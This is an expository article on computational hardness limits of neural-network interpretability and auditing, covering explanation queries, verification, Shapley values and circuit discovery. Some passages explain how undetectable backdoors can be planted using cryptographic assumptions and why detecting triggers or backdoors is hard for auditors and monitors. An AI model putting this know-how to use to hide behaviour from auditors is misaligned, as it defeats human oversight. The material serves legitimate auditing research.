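# Computational hardness limits on interpretability and auditing of neural networks

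## What does it mean for reading a network to be computationally hard?

A neural network is a function built from many simple arithmetic units. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. Interpretability research tries to explain how those weights produce the network's behaviour. Auditing has a narrower aim, which is to check a finished model for some property, such as the absence of hidden behaviour, on behalf of people who did not build it. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, applies to both. Several of its theorems imply that some questions about a network cannot be answered efficiently, even by someone who has the complete network.

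Reading a network can be computationally hard even though nothing in a weight file is encrypted. An auditor with *white-box access* sees the architecture and every weight, and can run the network on any input. An auditor with *black-box access* can only submit inputs and look at outputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses these terms for someone trying to detect tampering. Its white-box detector gets a full description of the model, and the only restriction is that it must finish in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the model's size. The hardness results about white-box auditors all depend on that restriction.

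A black-box auditor lacks information, because many different networks would still fit the answers she has after a thousand queries. A white-box auditor has the weights, which determine the network's output on every input and therefore the answer to any question about those outputs. But she may not have enough computing time to work that answer out.

Factoring is a familiar example. Anyone can read the product of two 130-digit primes, a number of about 260 digits, and it determines the primes completely. A computer can multiply the primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product takes far longer. When Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored a 260-digit challenge number in September 2026, the computation took about 4,900 GPU-days. Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit one later that month, so the record is still rising, and nobody has proved that a fast factoring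 method doesn't exist. Most of the hardness claims in this subject likewise rest on an assumption that researchers find very plausible but cannot prove.

### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the cost of solving them grows with the size of the input. When the question is about a network, the network itself is part of the input. Most of the examples in the table below come from Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, who studied classifiers with binary input features and a binary output, built from layers of ReLU units. (A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.)

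| Class | What it contains | Example question about a network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time | What is the output on this input? |
| NP | Yes/no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can changing at most *k* features of this input change the output? |
| coNP | Yes/no problems where every "no" has such a proof | Do these features, held fixed, guarantee the output whatever the other features are? |
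| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ) | Yes/no problems of the form "is there an A such that for every B ...?", ending in a polynomial-time check | Is there a set of at most *k* features that guarantees the output? |
| #P | Counting problems: how many short proofs does an NP question have? | With these features fixed, how many settings of the others give output 1? |

In the NP example, anyone given the altered input can confirm that it works by running the network once. In the coNP example, one counterexample proves that the answer is no, but proving that the answer is yes seems to require ruling out every setting of the free features. The second level nests one search inside the other, so an auditor who guesses the right set of features still needs a coNP check to confirm the guess. Most researchers believe that P is strictly smaller than NP and coNP, that those two are strictly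 smaller than the second level, and that counting is harder still, but no one has proved even that P differs from NP.

A *reduction* is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. If A is hard, B must be too, because a fast method for B would also solve A quickly. Barceló and colleagues prove the hardness of the NP example by a reduction from vertex cover, and the construction here is similar. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether one can pick *k* dots in a graph (dots joined by lines) so that every line has at least one picked end. Build a network with one binary input per dot, set to 1 if the dot is picked, and one hidden ReLU unit per line. The unit for the line between dots *u* and *v* computes ReLU(1 − *x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ), which is 1 if neither end is picked and 0 otherwise. The output unit returns 1 exactly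 when all the hidden units output 0.

When every feature is 0, no dot is picked, so the network outputs 0 (for any graph with at least one line). Changing at most *k* features can flip that output exactly when *k* dots are enough to cover every line. A fast general method for deciding whether such a change exists would therefore solve vertex cover quickly. Vertex cover is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it, so the same method would solve every problem in NP quickly.

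This network has only one hidden layer, every weight into or out of that layer is −1, and a few words are enough to describe what each unit does. An interpretability researcher would call every component fully understood. The question about the whole network is still NP-hard, so this kind of hardness does not depend on the weights being irregular.

### Worst cases, typical cases and planted cases

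NP-hardness is a *worst-case* notion. Assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm solves every instance, but many instances may still be easy. The network above is exactly as hard to read as the vertex cover problem is to solve on the graph behind it, and that problem is easy when the graph is a tree. The proof does not show that the networks people actually train are hard to read. Barceló and colleagues list this reliance on the worst case among the limitations of their framework, and suggest looking for parameters that track practical difficulty more closely.

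*Average-case* hardness is a stronger claim. It means that every efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. That share can be far below 100%, because always giving the more common answer to a yes/no question is right at least half the time. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, point out that an algorithm that is fast on 70% of inputs but takes exponential time on the rest can hardly be called efficient on average. They adopt Leonid Levin's definition, which permits slow runs if they are rarer the longer they take: for some constant *c* > 0, the probability of needing more than time *T* on inputs of size *n* is at most a polynomial in *n* divided by *T*ᶜ. Training with a random seed defines a distribution over networks, but nobody knows how to prove much about it. Bogdanov and Trevisan described applying their theory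 to natural problems and distributions as an outstanding open question, and trained networks are a particularly difficult case.

One result falls between these two notions. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether small random changes to the weights remove worst-case hardness. An adversary picks a network with coefficients between −1 and 1, and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is then added to every weight and bias. The task is to decide exactly whether the output ever exceeds a threshold. Even with the noise, no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time for every network the adversary might pick, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The hard cases are therefore not isolated points in weight space. The technical report does not claim that typical trained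 networks are hard to verify, and the adversary still chooses the starting network.

An approximate answer is sometimes easier to compute. The counting question in the table is #P-complete even for a perceptron, a network without hidden layers, but Barceló and colleagues show that for perceptrons an efficient algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the true count. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for networks with hidden layers. An estimate that is correct to within 10 per cent must be 0 when the true count is 0 and positive otherwise, so it would reveal whether there are any inputs to count. Determining that is already NP-hard, because a network can encode a logic formula. Ordinary sampling can estimate the fraction of inputs to within about a percentage point after ten thousand runs, but it can't distinguish none from one in a trillion, and a hidden rule would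 presumably affect about that few inputs. Estimating the largest output a network can produce is also hard. In Soltanalian's construction, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network that reaches a certain maximum from one that never exceeds nine tenths of it.

Someone who wants to hide something in a network needs more than NP-hardness. She has to produce hard instances on demand, and she normally wants to know their solutions herself. Factoring suits this purpose because she can pick two primes at random and publish their product. More generally, she needs a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its value on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that yields that value, except with very small probability. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that no cryptography is possible without one-way functions. Whether P ≠ NP would be enough to guarantee that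 they exist was already a long-standing open question when they wrote. A cryptographic assumption therefore assumes more than P ≠ NP, but it provides hard, randomly generated instances whose maker knows the solution. Goldwasser and colleagues rely on such assumptions, including the security of digital signatures and the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Program obfuscation, which rewrites code so that it reveals little beyond its behaviour, also requires cryptographic assumptions.

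Worst-case and cryptographic hardness results do not imply each other. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, makes this point about backdoors, hidden rules that change a model's behaviour on special inputs. Many instances of backdoor detection may still be easy even if a theorem shows that the problem is hard in the worst case. A cryptographic theorem about one planted construction does not establish how hard the worst case is.

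### Why Rice's theorem does not settle the matter

Writers on AI safety often cite Rice's theorem (1953) instead. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it. "Gives an acceptable output on every input" seems to be such a property, and Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use the theorem to conclude that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends discussing this argument in class right after the theorem's proof. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, discusses undecidability for general programs alongside NP-completeness for networks, and cautions that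 these are worst-case results.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Given a program *M* and an input *i*, we can build a new program that first runs *M* on *i* and, only if that run ends, behaves like a program that has the property. If *M* never stops, the new program never produces an output, so it lacks the property. (If programs that never produce an output have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.) A procedure that could decide the property could therefore decide whether *M* halts on *i*, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that for all programs.

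The argument from Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, but a feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations and stops. Melo and colleagues themselves note that if the input is *L* bits long, one can try all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output, so the question is decidable, though intractable. For 100 binary inputs, that means about 1.27 × 10³⁰ checks, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion per second. The obstacle is running time, which Rice's theorem doesn't address. The number of possible inputs doesn't by itself show that a question is hard, because there may be a faster method than trying them all. A perceptron with 100 binary inputs has the same number of possible inputs, yet Barceló and colleagues show that the minimum-change question is easy to answer for it. One can rank the features by how strongly each supports the current output, flip the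 top *k*, and see whether the output changes.

Undecidability can return when something in the system has no upper bound. Melo and colleagues note that a model that always halts can become part of an agent that may never halt if the model is run in a loop, and that capping the number of steps restores decidability. Unbounded input length and unbounded numerical precision also make analysis harder. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that, for an idealised kind of transformer, the architecture behind current language models, deciding whether two models are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst case requires exponential memory. The same paper mentions a proof that verification becomes undecidable for more realistic transformers if their precision is finite but can grow without limit. However, any particular deployed model has a fixed precision and a maximum input length.

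*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, grants that one fixed finite system is decidable, though possibly intractable. But it argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn itself into, and that no algorithm supplies one. That may well be right about this guarantee, but an audit requires much less. An auditor examines one finished model, and if the model changes, she has a new model to audit.

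### Four questions an auditor may ask

The computational difficulty of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor wants to know. If the model approves or refuses loans, she may ask why it refused a particular applicant. All four of the hard rows in the table above are versions of that question, so the difficulty of even this one question ranges from NP to #P, depending on what she would accept as an explanation.

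She may instead ask which parts of the network produce a behaviour, such as its treatment of applicants with short credit histories. She then searches over sets of components rather than sets of input features. A network with *n* components has 2ⁿ such sets, but as with the inputs, we can't tell from that number alone whether there is a faster method than checking every set.

An auditor may also ask whether the model contains a hidden rule, or backdoor, at all. Wurm formalises one version of this question by asking whether a fixed region of the input can be filled, using a finite list of allowed values for each position, so that the model gives a chosen output whatever the rest of the input contains. For ReLU networks, this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Robustness certification, the standard check that no small change to an input alters the output,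 is only coNP-complete. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time method can decide every case of the backdoor problem, even if it can call a robustness checker. The proof relies on the finite lists, and Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard with continuous values.

Finally, she may ask whether a given input is a trigger, meaning one that sets off a hidden rule. If she is given a candidate filling for the region in Wurm's version, she no longer has to search for one and only has to check that it works on every input, which is a coNP problem. A monitor watching a deployed model has less information. It receives one complete input, usually with no hint about which part is suspect and no trusted copy of the model to compare outputs with.

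## How hard is it to explain a single output?

Barceló and colleagues precisely define three kinds of answer that a refused loan applicant might accept, and call the corresponding questions explainability queries. Each query is about a model *M* with *n* binary features and an input *x* or part of one.

The *smallest change* query is whether, for a given number *k*, changing at most *k* features of *x* can change the output. The applicant might learn that closing one credit card would have been enough for approval. A set of features is a *sufficient reason* if every input that agrees with *x* on those features has the same output as *x*. The *smallest sufficient reason* query is whether *k* or fewer of the applicant's features guarantee the refusal. *Counting completions* means fixing the values of some features and counting the ways to fill in the rest that give output 1. Dividing this count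 by the total number of ways to fill them in gives the probability of approval if the missing features are independent coin flips.

The only purpose of the number *k* is to turn the search for a minimum into a yes/no question. Anyone who can answer it for every *k* can find the minimum by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### A worked example

The logic formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃) is true when all three of its clauses are true. A small ReLU network can compute it with one hidden unit per clause. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 otherwise. The output unit computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the hidden units).

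| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₃) | ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that output 1 means approval and that the applicant is (1,1,1), so she is refused. Changing x₂ gives (1,0,1), which has output 1, so the smallest change that gets her approved has size one. Changing only x₁ or only x₃ would not get her approved.

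Her two smallest sufficient reasons are {x₂, x₃} and {x₁, x₂}. When x₂ and x₃ are both 1, the unit ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 whatever x₁ is. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the same unit outputs 1 if x₃ is 1, and the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if x₃ is 0. The set {x₁, x₃} fails because (1,0,1) gets approval, and no single feature is enough. As for counting, two of the eight inputs give output 1 when nothing is fixed, and one of four does when x₃ is fixed at 1.

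An auditor can read {x₂, x₃} off the weights of one hidden unit, but must combine two units to get {x₁, x₂}. With three hidden units there are few combinations to consider, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units.

### Why the general problem is hard

The same construction works for any formula made of clauses. The unit for a clause computes ReLU(1 − the number of its conditions that hold), where "not x₁" counts as 1 − x₁. The vertex cover network described earlier is the special case where every clause has the form (xᵤ or xᵥ). Deciding whether some assignment makes a formula true is easy with two variables per clause, as in the example, but NP-complete with three.

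Take such a formula, build its network, and run it once on the input with every feature at 0. If the output is 1, the formula has a satisfying assignment and there is nothing left to decide. If the output is 0, each query on this input answers a question about the formula:

- With *k* = *n*, the smallest change query has the answer "yes" exactly when a satisfying assignment exists.
- The empty set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when no satisfying assignment exists.
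- With nothing fixed, the number of completions is the number of satisfying assignments, and computing that number is #P-complete even with two variables per clause.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. Starting from all the features and dropping them one at a time while the rest remain sufficient leads to a set from which nothing more can be dropped. But a completely different set may be far smaller, so finding the minimum also requires searching over sets. Barceló and colleagues prove that this query is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They reduce from a problem that Christopher Umans had already shown to be complete for that level, which is to decide, given a list of conditions that forces a formula to be true, whether some *k* of them are enough to force it.

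ReLU units can imitate logic gates as well as clauses. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not" for a binary input, ReLU(x₁ + ... + xₘ − (m − 1)) computes "and" for *m* binary inputs, and combining these two gives "or". Barceló and colleagues use these gates to turn any Boolean circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time. Questions about networks are therefore at least as hard as the same questions about Boolean circuits.

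They compare multilayer ReLU networks with perceptrons and with *free binary decision diagrams*, a generalisation of decision trees. To evaluate a diagram, one starts at the root, reads one feature at each node and follows the matching branch to a leaf. Branches may merge, but no path reads the same feature twice.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
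| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

One can count completions in a decision diagram by working up from the leaves, because each node's share of positive inputs is the average of its two branches' shares. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-complete, even for plain decision trees, although it is easy to check whether a given set of features is sufficient. For perceptrons, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy, because the feature ranking that solves the smallest change query also solves this problem. Counting completions for a perceptron amounts to counting the ways to pack a knapsack, which is #P-complete when the weights are long numbers but easy when they are small integers. For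 multilayer networks, counting stays #P-complete even with small integer weights, because the clause encoding needs no larger ones.

The difficulty comes from how the function is represented, not from the function itself. A decision tree with five internal nodes computes the same function as the network in the worked example, and three of the four queries are easy on trees of any size. But converting a network into a tree or a diagram can take exponential time and space, so conversion doesn't avoid the difficulty in general.

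Barceló and colleagues call one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to a query, if the query falls into a lower complexity class for the first. By this definition, decision diagrams and perceptrons are both more interpretable than multilayer networks for finding the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason, but neither is more interpretable than the other overall. They wanted to see whether common opinion about which models are readable has a counterpart in complexity theory, and for these model classes it mostly does. They don't claim that their definition is the right notion of interpretability.

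### What the results imply about depth

Every hardness proof in the table's last column works even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the table cannot support another common view, that shallow networks are easier to explain than deep ones.

Barceló and colleagues use *parameterised complexity* to look for a difference, treating *k* as a small number separate from the size of the network. Vertex cover and clique (do *k* dots exist that are all joined to each other?) are both NP-complete. But an algorithm can solve vertex cover in time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, so a large graph is manageable if *k* is small. Researchers believe that clique has no algorithm whose running time depends on the same power of the graph's size as *k* grows. The W(Maj) hierarchy is a series of classes that sorts such problems by the depth of Boolean circuits built from majority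 gates.

For networks with 3*t* + 3 layers, the smallest change query is at least as hard as level *t* of that ladder and no harder than level 3*t* + 7. The query is therefore at level 10 or below for networks with 6 layers (*t* = 1) and at level 11 or above for networks with 36 layers (*t* = 11). If the levels are distinct, which nobody has proved, the query is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6.

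The theorem also requires the number of digits in each weight to be at most logarithmic in the number of neurons, and it does not settle whether networks with 10 layers are harder to explain than networks with 9. It gives auditors only weak support for preferring shallow models.

### Real-valued inputs and verification

Most networks take real numbers as inputs, so an auditor cannot list them all. The corresponding problem is *neural network verification*, which means deciding whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given unsafe set. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) credits the proof that this is NP-complete to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021). Certifying that no such input exists is the coNP version of the problem.

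If an unsafe input exists, there is a short proof of it, even though the input may contain real numbers with infinitely many digits. The proof lists whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input through. With those choices fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find an unsafe input or rule one out for that list. A network with *m* ReLUs has up to 2ᵐ such lists, and verifiers are designed mainly to avoid checking most of them.

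The clause encoding needs a repair here because all three hidden units in the worked example output 0 at the input (½, ½, ½), so the network outputs 1 at a point that is not a truth assignment. The same would happen with an unsatisfiable formula, as long as every clause has at least two variables. One remedy is to compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x and also subtract the results inside the output unit. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1. The output then reaches 1 only at a binary input that satisfies every clause, so deciding whether the output can reach 1 is NP-hard.

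Checking a sufficient reason is also a verification query, which tests whether the class can change when the chosen features are fixed and the others vary. Definitions differ in how the other features may vary, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows that the smallest sufficient set is hard to find under all three common definitions. If the other features may take any value within some distance of the original, the problem remains complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, for both real-valued and binary inputs. If they are random and the output only has to persist with high probability, the problem is at least NP-hard and probably much harder. If they all take a single baseline value, such as black for a pixel, checking a set takes only one run of the network, but finding the smallest set is still NP-complete.

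Even finding a set close to the smallest is hard in the worst case. Under the baseline definition, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of *n*^(1−ε) of the minimum, for any ε > 0. Returning all *n* features explains nothing but is already within a factor of *n*, so an efficient algorithm can guarantee little improvement over that. When the other features can vary freely within a given distance, coming within a factor of *n*^(1/2−ε) is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Bassan and colleagues add that these results do not directly limit the running time of heuristics, which guarantee no particular quality.

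### Shapley values

Many practitioners want a score for each feature instead of a set of features. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, supplies one. Let *v*(*S*) be the average output over inputs that agree with *x* on the features in *S*. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)),

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave out *i*. In words, it is the change in the expected output when someone reveals feature *i*, averaged over all the orders in which she could reveal the features.

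For the applicant (1,1,1), the average output is ¼ with no features revealed or with any one revealed. Revealing x₁ and x₃ raises it to ½, while revealing x₂ together with either of the others lowers it to 0. Averaging each feature's effect over the six orders of revealing them gives x₂ a value of −¼ and both x₁ and x₃ a value of 0. Yet x₁ and x₃ each belong to a smallest sufficient reason, so a score of zero does not show that a feature had no part in the refusal.

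Shapley values always add up to the output minus the average output. In the example, they add up to 0 minus ¼, or −¼, and multiplying the average of ¼ by the eight inputs gives the number of inputs with output 1, which is two. Exact Shapley values for all of a network's features would therefore reveal how many inputs give output 1, a count that is #P-hard to compute. This argument assumes that the features are independent and uniformly random. The theorems usually assume independence too, as does the popular KernelSHAP software. Sampling can still estimate the values to within a small additive error.

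### Ensembles and additive models

The worked example suggests why replacing a neural network with a simpler model may not make its outputs easy to explain. Each clause in the example is a tiny decision tree on two features, and the formula is true when all three trees vote yes. A formula with a thousand clauses becomes a vote among a thousand such trees.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, work this out for random forests, boosted trees and votes among linear models. For these ensembles, the four queries in the table above have exactly the same complexity as for multilayer networks, and Shapley values are #P-hard. Shrinking the individual trees to a constant size changes nothing. Reducing the number of trees does help: a fixed number of trees has only polynomially many combinations of leaves, and most of the queries become tractable. (The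 smallest sufficient reason can't, since it is NP-complete for one tree.)

Explaining an output becomes hard, however, with just two linear models. A single linear model compares a weighted sum with a threshold. If two models must both vote yes, one can require the sum to be at least 1,000 and the other at most 1,000, so the sum must be exactly 1,000. Checking whether any input satisfies both is then the subset sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to an exact total. This problem is NP-complete when the numbers have many digits.

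*Additive models* are considered even easier to read. They compute a separate function of each feature and add up the results, so a user can plot each function. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find that the difficulty depends on what values the features may take. If each feature has a short fixed list of values, one can try them all, find the largest and smallest contribution of each feature, and compute the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason in polynomial time. With real-valued features, or whole numbers from a wide range, this still works when the functions are smooth splines. But when each function is itself a neural network or a boosted tree ensemble, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-hard, because a single long number can carry as much information as many binary features.

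How hard Shapley values are to compute can also depend on whether the model outputs a number or a decision. An additive spline model that predicts a number, such as a credit score, adds up the features' contributions, so a feature's Shapley value is its contribution minus its average contribution. If a threshold turns the same score into an approval or a refusal, computing the Shapley values becomes #P-complete.

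### Explaining one output or the whole model

All of these queries except the bare count concern one applicant. A *global* question covers every input, for instance whether a feature is *redundant*, meaning it never affects any output. Whether global questions are harder than local ones depends on the model.

In the worked example no feature is redundant, although two are enough to explain the refusal of (1,1,1). In *Less Is Harder Than More*, a single-author preprint, Simas (2026) proves that when every combination of input values can occur, exactly one smallest set of features determines all the outputs, and it consists of the features that are not redundant. An auditor can therefore test the features one by one, without searching among rival sets as she does for a local explanation.

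Each test is still coNP-complete for functions given as Boolean circuits, and the clause encoding gives the same hardness for networks. If we add a new input *y* and a hidden unit ReLU(1 − *y*) to the network of any formula, the new input is redundant exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. Whether at most *k* features matter is also a coNP question, since a "no" answer can be proved with *k* + 1 pairs of inputs, where each pair differs only in a different feature and gives two different outputs. So for networks, the global question is in a lower complexity class than the local one.

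For additive classifiers whose features take values from a given list, the order of difficulty is reversed. Bassan and colleagues show that local reasons are easy to find, but deciding whether a feature is redundant is coNP-complete. A feature with a small contribution matters only if the other contributions can add up to a total just short of the threshold, so checking whether it matters is again a subset-sum problem.

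These definitions cover combinations of features that never occur in practice, such as a photograph of a dog with half its pixels replaced by noise. An explanation that only has to hold for realistic inputs may be shorter. Simas tested a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to determine the prediction, but the number rose to 15 when all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations were included. Restricting the inputs doesn't in general make the problem easier, though. Once some combinations are excluded, there can be several different smallest sets, and for models given as Boolean circuits, choosing among them is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

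### What provable explainers manage in practice

The smallest sufficient reason is too hard to compute for ordinary networks, so provable explainers try removing features one at a time, using one verifier query per feature to check whether the remaining ones suffice. The result is *subset-minimal*, meaning that no remaining feature can be removed, though a smaller sufficient reason may exist. It can also depend on the order of removal. In the worked example, trying to remove x₁ first leaves {x₂, x₃}, and trying to remove x₃ first leaves {x₁, x₂}.

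In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range guaranteed to contain the original output, so any reason that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. If a check fails, the program looks for a counterexample that also changes the original network's prediction. If it finds none, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The times are averages per image over 100 images, and the number of weights is calculated from the published layer sizes.

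| Images | Hidden layers | Weights | Time without merging | Time with merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7 fully connected | 0.4 million | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 4.2 million | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 0.6 million | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

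The number of weights does not reliably predict how long an explanation takes to compute. The traffic sign network has about a seventh as many weights as the photograph network, but took nearly nine times as long. The guarantee is also narrower than in the definition of Barceló and colleagues, because the values of the free pixels may only change by a limited amount. The explanations are not short either. After 100 seconds on a digit image of 784 pixels, the faster method still kept 204 pixels on average, and the slower one kept 409.

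Heuristic explainers are much faster. Anchors, a widely used program that tests candidate reasons on random samples, took about a second or less per image. The sets it returned were actually sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. This bears on whether hardness matters in practice, because a user who sees only the fast output cannot tell which sets are sufficient.

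A single output can be easier to explain if the model is designed for that purpose. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for additive models whose components are small neural networks. The algorithm bounds how far each feature could push the total towards the decision threshold, sorts the features by that amount, and then runs a binary search for the shortest sufficient list. The search needs only about log *n* queries to the whole model. Each of these queries is still NP-hard in the worst case, but most of the work consists of queries to the single-input components.

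On a breast cancer dataset, the algorithm took 36 seconds and found explanations with 4 features on average, while dropping features one by one took over 10 minutes and left about 16. The algorithm was also faster on a credit dataset. On a home equity loan dataset it was slower, taking 318 seconds against 146 or 250 for the one-by-one method (depending on the order of features), but its explanations were again shorter. Replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time to between 5 and 7 seconds on the two lending datasets, but the verifier then confirmed only 31% and 25% of the explanations. Sampling missed important peaks even in one-dimensional functions, where it seems safest.

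For ordinary networks, these methods still cannot find the *smallest* reason even on toy problems, since thirty features already have over a billion subsets. They can find subset-minimal reasons for networks like those in the table. In February 2026, Bassan and colleagues wrote that verification queries do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and large language models have at least a thousand times as many weights as the photograph network. Verifiers have improved quickly and will probably handle larger networks in time, though NP-hardness gives no reason to expect steady progress.

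Another approach is to train the network to explain its own predictions. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues add an output that marks a set of features. They penalise the network during training if the set is large, or if the prediction changes when the remaining features do. The trained networks produce concise sets much faster than programs that search afterwards, at comparable accuracy, and the method works on ImageNet photographs, which are far larger than the images in the table. However, training uses an adversarial attack to look for values of the remaining features that change the prediction, and the attack can fail even when such values exist. An auditor who needs a guarantee still has to run a verifier on the marked set.

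## How hard is it to find the circuit behind a behaviour?

A *network circuit*, or circuit, is a subset of a neural network's components that accounts for a given behaviour. For example, an auditor might look for the circuit that handles applicants with short credit histories in a loan model. Researchers choose what counts as a component, which can be a neuron, a convolutional filter, an attention head or a connection between two of these. To test a subset, they usually keep its components, switch the others off or fix them at some constant value, and compare the output with that of the full network. Circuit discovery is the search for a small subset that passes this test.

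*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two binary inputs and six components. Its output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

| Component | Value |
| --- | --- |
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The circuit {v₁} also outputs x₂. So does {v₂, v₄}, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Of the 64 subsets, 16 match the network on all four inputs. On the single input (0,1), 32 subsets match the network, including {v₄}, which gives the wrong output whenever x₁ is 1.

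A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ subsets. Only about 79 million of them have five components or fewer, and a computer could test those one by one. But testing the roughly 5.4 × 10²⁰ subsets with exactly 20 components would take about 17,000 years at a billion tests per second. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that no efficient method works for every network, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, though a clever method might still avoid most of these tests on some networks.

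### The queries and their complexity

Adolfi and colleagues study multilayer ReLU networks with a yes/no output and treat each neuron as a component. Their queries come in a *local* version, about one or more given inputs, and a *global* version, about every possible input. In the table, "some *k* neurons" means a set of at most *k*.

| Query | Question | Local | Global |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
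| Sufficient circuit | Do some *k* neurons give the network's output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | Does removing some *k* neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Clamping | Does fixing some *k* neurons at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching | Does giving some *k* neurons their values from a run on another input produce that run's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
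| Necessary circuit | Do some *k* neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |
| Counting | How many sufficient circuits have at most *k* neurons? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Π₂ᵖ is the complement class of Σ₂ᵖ and contains questions of the form "for every A, is there a B?". In global ablation and clamping, a single set of neurons has to change the output on every input. The paper's discussion describes both the local and global versions of these queries as NP-complete, but its proofs and table of results establish this only for the local versions, and the global versions may be harder.

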